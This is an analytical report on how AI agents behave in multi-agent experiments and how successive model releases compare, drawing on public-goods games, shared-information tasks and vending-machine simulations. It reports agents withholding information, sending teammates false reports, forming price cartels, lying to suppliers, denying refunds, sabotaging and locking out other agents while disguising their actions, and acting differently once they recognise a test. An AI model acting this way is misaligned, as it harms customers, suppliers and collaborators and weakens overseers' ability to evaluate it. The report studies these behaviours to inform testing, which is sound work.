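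In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 agents, the GPT-4o agents began by contributing 95 percent of the time and the o1 agents 20 percent. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 somewhat more, until the group's overall contribution rate settled below 50 percent. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in the same group, but groups with more o1 agents earned less. An owner who compared o1 only with the other agents in its group would have judged it favorably throughout.

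The reasoning models often did less to enforce cooperation, too. GPT-4o paid to punish a player who had treated someone else unfairly in 98 of 100 trials, while o1 did so in 59. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, punishing slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied enforcement in a longer game, in which seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pool, which grew by 60 percent. In the group that allowed sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another agent one token or take away three. If nobody used sanctions, each agent would earn 52 tokens per round when everyone contributed the full 20, and 40 when nobody contributed.

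| | Average contribution | Payoff per round | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 |

The paper's subtitle calls reasoning models free-riders. That fits o1-mini, which contributed five tokens or fewer 69 percent of the time, but not o3-mini at medium effort, which never contributed that little.

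The three o3-mini settings are the most useful rows for judging an upgrade, because the model stays the same and only the amount of reasoning changes. More reasoning raised contributions but lowered payoffs. At high effort, the agents earned less than they would have by contributing nothing and leaving each other alone. Punishment probably explains this, since each token spent on it destroys four in total. A tester who measured only contributions would have recorded an improvement. The high-effort result comes from a single run, so it needs repeating.

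Both studies are early and tested models that their makers have since replaced. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* found that two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, behaved differently from each other. But because the two models come from different makers, the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

### A stronger model when helping is free

In a social dilemma, an agent has a selfish reason not to help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that reason. Ten agents running the same model act as the staff of a company for 20 rounds. Between them they hold 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory shows which agent holds each piece.

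During its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks any number of times, at no cost. It keeps a copy of everything it sends, so helping does not change its own earnings. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

The best policy is for each agent to ask for every missing piece, answer every request truthfully and submit each task as soon as it has all four pieces. Requests made in one round lead to a submission in the next, so each agent finishes two tasks every two rounds. Ten agents would therefore complete about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more because copies of the information spread during the game. Yadav and colleagues use 204 as the ceiling.

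To find out why models fell short, they automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software makes the requests, it asks for every missing piece and the agents decide whether to reply, so a low score should mean the agents are unwilling to help. When software replies, it answers every request truthfully and the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score should mean they lack skill. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling, averaged over five runs.

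| | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

When replies are automated, an agent's result depends on its own requests and submissions, so this condition is close to a solo test. In it, o3 scored 94.9 percent and the weaker o3-mini scored 92.1 percent. With nothing automated, o3 completed a third as many tasks as o3-mini. A company that replaced o3-mini with o3 would therefore have seen the pattern of a social regression, in which S stays the same or rises slightly and W falls sharply.

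The automation test does not explain this gap, because the two models score almost the same on skill and on willingness to help (15.2 and 17.2 percent). The gap must come from something that appears only when the agents handle both sides.

Automating requests should also make the game easier, and it did for five of the eight models. But o3-mini fell from 50.4 to 17.2 percent and GPT-5-mini from 38.6 to 18.6. Yadav and colleagues attribute such low scores to agents withholding information, but their other measures do not fit this explanation well. GPT-5-mini answered 65 percent of the automated requests, up from 45 percent when agents made their own, yet completed about half as many tasks. o3-mini submitted only 61 percent of the tasks for which it had every piece, down from 95 percent. The automated requests may have overwhelmed these agents, in which case the test changed the behaviour it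 was meant to isolate.

The ordinary games give a better indication. In them, o3 answered 60 percent of requests and submitted 45 percent of the tasks it was able to finish, while o3-mini did about 95 percent of both. An appendix gives lower figures for what appear to be the same runs (48 and 17 percent for o3, 71 and 51 percent for o3-mini), but o3 scores below o3-mini in both sets.

The agents also wrote private notes each round. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting an agent's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39 percent of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining. This suggests that o3 mistook a shared job for a market. But how often a model used these phrases did not reliably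 predict its performance. In the runs that supplied these notes, o3-mini hardly ever used them yet completed only 27 tasks per run, compared with o3's 34.

Doubling the number of agents or adding ten rounds did not close the gap. With 20 agents, o3 reached 18 percent of the ceiling and o3-mini reached 47 percent. With ten agents and 30 rounds, o3 reached 25 percent and o3-mini reached 49 percent.

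Yadav and colleagues also conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. They compared how many tasks each model completed with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found a correlation of 0.16. With only eight models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with a strong trend in either direction or no trend. Comparisons between models from the same company are also mixed, since o3 did worse than o3-mini but Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

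### Remedies for unhelpful agents

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. The first spelled out the best policy in the instructions. The second paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of the revenue from a task, for each piece it shared. The third hid other agents' revenue, public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

| | No remedy | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sharing | Information hidden |
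|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which fits the view that o3 had been withholding information. Even so, o3 with the bonus completed slightly fewer tasks than o3-mini without it.

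For other models, the automation test did not predict which change would work best. It had classed GPT-5-mini and o3-mini as skilled but unwilling, so the bonus should have helped them most, but both gained more from clearer instructions. The effect of hiding information is harder to interpret because it changed three things at once. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15 percent fewer tasks when information was hidden, but the uncertainty of about 22 tasks is larger than the drop.

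Spelling out the policy helped all eight models and takes almost no effort. It was possible because the best policy was known and every agent was on the same side. A purchasing agent that followed the same rule with outside suppliers would tell them its budget whenever they asked.

### When a better model makes a team less useful

Companies also assign teams of agents to a single job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, agents that debated, agents directed by a coordinator, and agents that had a coordinator but could also message each other directly. It tested 260 configurations across nine models and six sets of tasks. Every system had the same tools and the same total amount of text to reason with.

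| Tasks | Tools | Single agent's success | Change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 5 | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 3 | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line work | 2 | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 7 | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a game | 4 | 57% | −70% to −39% |
| Office work | 16 | 63% | −11% to +6% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. In financial analysis, agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time, and a coordinator combined their findings. In the planning tasks, the steps had to be done in order. For example, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the crafting agent had anything useful to do.

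Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. A more capable agent leaves less for a team to improve, but the team still has the overhead of exchanging messages. They call this their most robust finding. But the term for how single-agent success changes the value of extra agents did not pass their strictest statistical check. Single-agent success itself did pass, but it mainly reflects how easy a task is. Their table also shows one kind of team slightly outperforming a single agent in office work, an exception to the pattern.

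Crossing this threshold is not a social regression, because stronger models generally raised the success of teams as well. W could therefore rise while the team's advantage over a single agent disappeared. A company upgrading the model in a team should also test a single upgraded agent, which may do the job as well at much lower cost, since teams with both a coordinator and direct messages used about six times as much text as a single agent.

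### New tools and shared resources

Kim and colleagues also report that teams do worse on tasks that involve many tools. They suggest that a team has to divide its text budget, which leaves each agent too little to manage the tools. The evidence is thin because each set of tasks had a fixed number of tools, so the effect of tools cannot be separated from the effects of other differences between the tasks. Teams made little difference on the office tasks, which had 16 tools, and the largest losses came on the planning tasks, which had four. Kim and colleagues themselves call the result a directional pattern.

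None of the experiments here runs the same group with and without a tool, which would be the direct way to test it. The evidence on tools is therefore the weakest for any upgrade considered so far.

The closest case is an experiment by Huang and colleagues with an action much like the queue-jumping tool in the booking example. Three agents, A, B and C, queue in that order for one processor. Each has a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The processor costs $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. Every agent starts with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the low price, and receives $500 for completing it. An agent that has just finished a stage can move one other agent to the front of the queue.

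In four of six trials, A used this power after its first stage. It moved C forward but never B, and C usually did the same for A. In one log, A gave its reason as "Creating an ally". When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to finish both stages while B finished neither. Huang and colleagues class this as monopolisation.

Whether W fell depends on the measure. If nobody could change the order, the rules imply that all three agents would finish their first stage, using 18 of the 20 cheap hours. No agent could then afford its second stage, which would cost $600. The power to change the order raises the number of finished jobs from zero to two, the most those 20 hours allow, but leaves B worse off. A tester would approve the tool based on the number of finished jobs but reject it based on the outcome for the worst-off agent.

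Huang and colleagues also tried charging $80 each time an agent moved another forward, and recorded fewer cases of monopolisation. But the fee did not clearly help B. A finished its job and C finished only its first stage, which left four cheap hours when B needed six. A fee set without considering the whole schedule may only make an unfair outcome wasteful instead.

Tools can also amplify the effects of an agent's ordinary attempts to get service. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested service 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000. Agents limited to one request per turn could not have produced this volume.

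A solo test would probably have made such a program look useful, as with the queue-jumping tool. Anthropic reports figures for a single run and does not compare groups that could and couldn't run background programs, so the example shows what can happen but not how often. A system-enforced limit on requests per agent would prevent the flood whichever model the agents ran.

### New channels between agents

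Anthropic suggests that one remedy for crowding is a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but the same kind of channel can harm outsiders. In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

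When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings. A competition authority that banned private messages between pricing agents would therefore lose the written agreement as evidence and might not lower prices. Anthropic does not report price levels with or without the private channel, so it is unclear from the experiment how much the channel added to prices.

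Sellers that can communicate do not always collude. Huang and colleagues let three sellers with a cost of 10 send each other messages over ten rounds. They counted a run as collusion if prices rose steadily or the market price stayed at 15 or above. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions favoured long-term returns, and in three of five when they also gave the sellers a patient personality. If the wording made no difference, a gap as large as the one between none and three would still occur about one time in six. The sellers could send messages in every run, so the experiment does not measure the effect of communication.

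A communication channel also gives an agent a chance to mislead others. Huang and colleagues tested this with two agents that shared the work of visiting squares on a map. Agent 1 knew the value of every target square, from −1 to 2. Agent 2 knew only what Agent 1 told it, and chose first. Both agents had instructions to maximise the team's score and, after that, their own. Over eight runs, 72 of Agent 1's 128 reports were false, and every run included false reports.

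In one round, Agent 1 reported a square worth 2 as worth 0, and a square worth 1 as worth 2. Agent 2 took the square worth 1, and Agent 1 took the one worth 2. The team scored 3, the same as it would have with honest reports. The same thing happened in all four rounds of the full run that Huang and colleagues print, so Agent 1 ended with 8 points and Agent 2 with 4. As in the trust game, a W that adds up everyone's points would not reveal this. A tester would have to check the messages against the facts or measure each party's share.

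Extra information can also stop agents from reaching a deal. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a supplier and a purchaser bargained for up to ten rounds. In one version, the supplier's cost was 70 and the purchaser would pay at most 150, so any price in between would benefit both. The researchers gave the supplier progressively more information about the purchaser, as a new research tool might.

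When the supplier knew that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other source, the two almost never reached an agreement, so they usually missed out on a joint gain of 80. When the supplier also knew the purchaser's limit, it captured up to 68 percent of the gain, equivalent to a price of about 124. The pattern was uneven, and in a version with lower costs, a vague hint of urgency slightly reduced the supplier's share. Each condition had only about three runs, so these results are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting the effects of an upgrade.

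A channel that opens only when agents need it may help them while reducing the risk of overload. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks agents' plans before they act. If the plans for a shared task look likely to fail, for example because two agents must lift an object together but only one plans to be there, the system connects the agents involved and sends them a description of the problem. This raised task success in two simulated environments but required more messages and more decisions. All the agents were working towards the same score, so the results do not show how rivals would use such a channel.

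## Comparisons of successive model releases

Most of the experiments so far compared settings on one model, or models from different makers. A company deciding on an upgrade needs to know whether the next release will do worse among other agents than the one it replaces. Two sets of tests come closest to answering this, because each gave successive Claude models the same multi-agent task. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, has the models run competing vending machines. Anthropic, Claude's maker, has had them share code, evidence and a server.

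### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-agent version, in which the agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some wholesalers quote unreasonable prices or try to cheat, reliable ones can go out of business, and customers may demand refunds at any time. The agent's only goal is to have the highest possible bank balance at the end of the year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

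In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own balance. *Andon Labs*, a page summarising the company's work for Anthropic, quotes instructions to the agents that only the most profitable will keep operating after the year and the others face shutdown. Such instructions encourage ruthless trading, so the results show how models behave under pressure to earn and may overstate how often they would fix prices in ordinary use.

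Even the single-agent version requires the agent to deal with others. The wholesalers answer emails and change their prices in response, so a low balance can come from careless stock-keeping, which is a loss of skill, or from bad deals with other parties.

The table lists the main Claude releases in order. The balances are averages over five or six runs without competitors.

| Release (2026) | Balance alone | Rivals in the Arena | Price-fixing in the Arena |
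|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | $8,018 | Other models | Formed cartels |
| Opus 4.7 (April) | $10,937 | GPT-5.5 | Formed cartels |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Much less than Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 | Less often than before |
| Fable 5 (June) | Less than Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 | Proposed every cartel |
| Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | In all six games |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

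Opus 4.6 clearly succeeded at making money on Vending-Bench. Futurism noted in February that Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500 on the same task. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had set up price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Opus 4.7 earned over a third more than Opus 4.6 when it traded alone, but it lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Vending-Bench Arena. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, as Opus 4.6 had done.

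### More honest and easier to cheat

Opus 4.8 behaved better but was a worse trader. Andon Labs found no lies about refunds and no attempts to control competitors through supplies. Price-fixing became less frequent but still occurred. After joining one cartel, an Opus 4.8 agent raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent, and agents often threatened a price war against sellers that strayed from the agreed price.

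As a buyer, though, Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty for long periods. In the Arena, where customers almost always choose the cheapest option, it priced a Coke well above its rivals' prices and kept that price after sales stopped.

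In its system card for Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic attributes the change to training. It says that training for business skill and for robustness against adversarial agents had contributed to Opus 4.7's dishonesty, and that removing this training left Opus 4.8 easier to cheat. Anthropic also rates Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. It says its safeguards close this gap in practice.

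The account is plausible. An agent that trades with cheats earns more by distrusting their offers and by bluffing about its own, so a reward for profit could strengthen both habits. But the two releases also differ in other ways, and isolating the effect of this training would require two models that differ only in that training.

An agent can also be good at business without being dishonest. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without lying. By September, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Astra never lied. The trade-off between business skill and honesty seen in Opus 4.7 and 4.8 is therefore evidence only about one company's training at one time.

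Whether Opus 4.8 was a social regression depends on which solo tests are used to measure S. If S is the balance from Vending-Bench 2, it fell, and a company that ran this test would have been warned. A company that relied on general tests would have seen an improvement, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, judges the model more honest than Opus 4.7 and better in its other capabilities. After the upgrade, that company's purchasing agent would have lost far more to the same dishonest wholesalers.

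The verdict also depends on whose money is included in W. Opus 4.7's lies moved money from suppliers to its owner, while Opus 4.8 was too trusting and lost its owner's money to suppliers and fraudsters.

### More reasoning, less memory

The result surprised Andon Labs, so it reran Opus 4.8 at a different effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. Opus 4.8 earned much more at "High" than it had at "Max", but still less than Opus 4.7.

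Andon Labs hypothesizes that the extra reasoning made the agent forget. Longer written reasoning fills the context window sooner, so the agent's software more often has to compact the history by replacing older material with a summary. Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at Max as at High, and its software compacted the history more than twice as often. If the hypothesis is right, upgrading an agent's reasoning can shorten its memory even when nobody changes the memory settings.

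The effort comparison supports the hypothesis but is not conclusive. Opus 4.8 also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes. This could result from forgetting, or it could be a separate bad habit that more reasoning encourages.

Crowding also cannot explain the whole gap between the two releases, because Opus 4.8 at High wrote about as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 at Max but earned less. The pattern does not hold for every model either, since changing the effort setting made little difference to Fable 5. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which used the original version of the test, found no clear link between an agent's failures and when its context window filled up. However, that study tested much older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a simpler simulation.

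A direct test would keep effort at Max and enlarge the context window, or keep effort at High and force more frequent summaries. Until then, anyone comparing two releases should check how much earlier context each one retains. Price-fixing may also depend on retention, since a seller that has lost track of an agreement is unlikely to keep to it.

### Did Fable 5 form more cartels?

Fable and Opus are separate lines of Anthropic models, so moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is as much a switch between products as a version upgrade. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena games in which Fable 5 faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 refused them. Because Opus 4.8 joined cartels only when invited, it would probably have shown no collusion in these games if GPT-5.5 had been its only rival.

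Fable 5 finished behind both rivals despite the cartels. It also lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it to a competitor as "market stabilization".

Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations outside the Arena, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. These simulations appear to be the 24 additional runs. The difference looks large but could be due to chance.

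Thirteen of the 24 runs ended in a cartel. If the choice of model made no difference, all 2,496,144 ways to pick which 13 they were would be equally likely. In 248,448 of these, the split between the two models is at least as uneven as nine to four, in either direction. The ratio, about 0.10, is the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference between the models could be due to chance.

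If one counts only the splits in which Fable 5 has more cartels, the p-value halves to just under 0.05. This is defensible because the Arena games had already pointed in that direction, but a finding that passes only the more lenient version of a test is weak. The runs do not show that the two models are alike either, since they are compatible with a true difference of almost zero and with one of more than 60 percentage points.

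Fable 5 sent its competitors about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and it tried to coordinate in more than twice as large a share of them. This implies at least twelve times as many attempts at coordination. Some of the difference in cartels may therefore come from Fable 5 being more willing to write to other agents in general, which could be an advantage in a shared project.

### Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and their rivals

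Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but it did not corrupt innocent partners. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), it was GPT-5.6 Sol that suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Opus 5 was the least reliable partner of the three. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Opus 5 also paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds across all six games. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and then said nothing for a week while both competitors undercut the Kimi agent.

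A tester cannot simply add these faults together, because the broken truces hurt rival sellers but probably lowered prices for customers.

TechFeed also notes that five days before these results appeared, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic's audit and the Arena put the model in different situations, and good behavior in one does not reliably predict good behavior in the other.

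Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. If the two releases were equally prone to form cartels, and cartels occurred in six of ten games, the chance that all six would fall in Opus 5's games and none in Opus 5.5's four is 1 in 210. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the change of rivals is a plausible one. Opus 5 played against a model that suggested a price floor, whereas Opus 5.5's rivals, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, did not collude. The thirty refusals are better evidence of a real improvement than the cartel counts because they come from Opus 5.5's own reasoning. To measure the improvement, Andon Labs would have to run Opus 5.5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, or Opus 5 against the newer pair. Keeping a partner population of older agents would make this comparison possible at every release.

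Dealings with suppliers did not improve in the same way. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In another, it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. Models often misremember figures, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

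Opus 5.5 also earned $1,947 less than Opus 5 on its own. Andon Labs reports a margin of error of $2,094 for Opus 5's average, so the drop may be noise.

OpenAI's models provide a clearer candidate for a social regression. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 when run alone, about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it kept goods that nobody had charged it for. S rose while the treatment of suppliers got worse. The change in W cannot be calculated because there is no measure of how much the suppliers lost.

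### Models that recognise the test

In November Andon Labs tested Fable 5.2, which ranked twelfth on the version of the test without competitors. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognised the test and recalled details from a paper about it, including that every product has a set sensitivity to price. It assumed a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It bargained weakly and placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

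Some of these suspicions were correct, since the public description of the test mentions dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and refund demands. If a release has been exposed to a description of the test, its results are not directly comparable with those of its predecessors. Its low rank may reflect caution about the test more than a lack of business sense.

Agents' awareness that they are in a simulation can make their conduct better or worse. One Opus 4.8 agent reasoned that the simulation permitted price coordination and went ahead with it, while another declined because collusion was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs observed that Opus 4.8 tended to refuse out of fear of consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. Fable 5 once noted that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation.

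Two analyses from November suggest that the problem is growing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The post calls this work very tentative, and the task involved only one agent.

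The other analysis, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), draws on Anthropic's audits, in which investigators look for signs inside the model that it treats a situation as a test and lets this influence a choice. They found such signs in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. An apparent improvement between releases may therefore come partly from the newer model recognizing tests better. However, the four-point rise from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 seems too small to explain why cartels formed in every game with Opus 5 and in none with Opus 5.5.

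In Anthropic's audit of Opus 5.5, which covered roughly 2,000 scenarios, the model scored better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). The same caution applies to that result.

### Groups that share code

In August 2026 Anthropic published comparisons of its models on tasks other than the pricing and job-queue experiments described earlier. Newer models generally did better. Two of the tasks had samples of hundreds of episodes, compared with a handful for Andon Labs. These results deserve at least as much weight as the Arena's. In the tasks where agents worked together, each group consisted of copies of one model. This corresponds to everyone upgrading at once, and these tasks did not test groups that mix models.

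One task was to build a browser-based fantasy game. Between 10 and 80 agents worked on it for 12 hours, each on its own virtual machine, with a shared forum and code repository. Agents submitted each finished change as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared code. If two agents have changed the same lines, their pull requests conflict and someone has to reconcile them.

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged into the shared version. The agents tended to abandon requests that conflicted. For both models, the share merged fell steeply as groups grew from 10 agents to 80, so a trial with 10 agents would have greatly overstated how well they performed in large teams. Agents running Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 merged most of the requests they opened.

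Anthropic also measured how much the agents worked on each other's code. For each agent, it averaged the proportion of each file that other agents had written, weighting each file by the agent's own share. An agent that wrote 90 percent of one file and 10 percent of another would score 0.18, and one that never touched anyone else's files would score 0.

By this measure, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Sharing was low for every model, and only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of merging with relatively high sharing. Keeping to separate files is sensible when the parts of a job are independent, but it fails when two parts have to fit together.

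None of this produced a good game. Every group's game ran at the wrong speed for human players and had a baffling interface. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference. The merge rate therefore measures how smoothly agents work together, and a company that used it as W would have recorded a large improvement when it still had no good game to offer its customers.

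In another trial, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings. Groups running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, and groups running Opus 4.8 found 41. Most of that difference may come from skill at finding flaws, since the agents did not depend on each other's work.

### Trusting the right agent

Newer Claude models were also better at noticing an unreliable source. In this experiment, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. It could find the liar only by noticing that one scout's reports contradicted the others'.

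As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' decisions fell to about 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. The models ranked in the same order in four scenarios. Because the scouts followed scripts, this is a solo test by this report's definition, but it measures a skill that agents need when they interact.

This is harder to reconcile with Opus 4.8's record of dealing with fraudulent wholesalers, unless the two situations call for different abilities. Comparing four reports of the same fact requires logic, but a buyer offered a worthless membership may have no contradiction to notice and has to judge whether the offer makes commercial sense.

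An agent that distrusts everyone, by contrast, will ignore a colleague who knows something important. Anthropic tested this with a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone knows favour one option and the facts only individuals know favour another. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in Ann's favour, and each also knows a different point in Ben's favour. Each agent alone sees Ann ahead by three to one, but Ben leads by four to three if they pool what they know.

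Groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85 percent of 400 episodes. The other models did so in 17 to 36 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, because the shared facts favored the worse option. The margin of error on the Mythos 5 figure is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap.

A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, whichever model it ran on. Solo tests of this kind would have shown almost no difference between Mythos 5 and its predecessors, although the groups' results differed by about 50 points. This is the opposite of a social regression, since S was roughly level and W was much higher. It supports interaction testing just as well, because a company that looked only at solo scores would have had little reason to choose the model that made its teams far more accurate.

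### Agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic based its last comparison on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three agents running the same model shared a machine, and each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The orders were incompatible because only one version could end up in service. The agents did not know about each other at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

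All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work. They stopped one another's programs, blocked access to the shared server and disguised what they were doing. Even Opus 4.8 planned to make one of its programs look harmless, although Andon Labs had found no deception apart from price-fixing when the model ran a simulated shop.

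The models differed most in how the conflicts ended. Anthropic classified an ending as a truce if all three agents agreed to a resolution, as force if one locked the others out, and as passivity if all but one gave up. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its 120 episodes, so its true rate is probably above 94 percent. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours, and many agents apologised in writing, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to step in.

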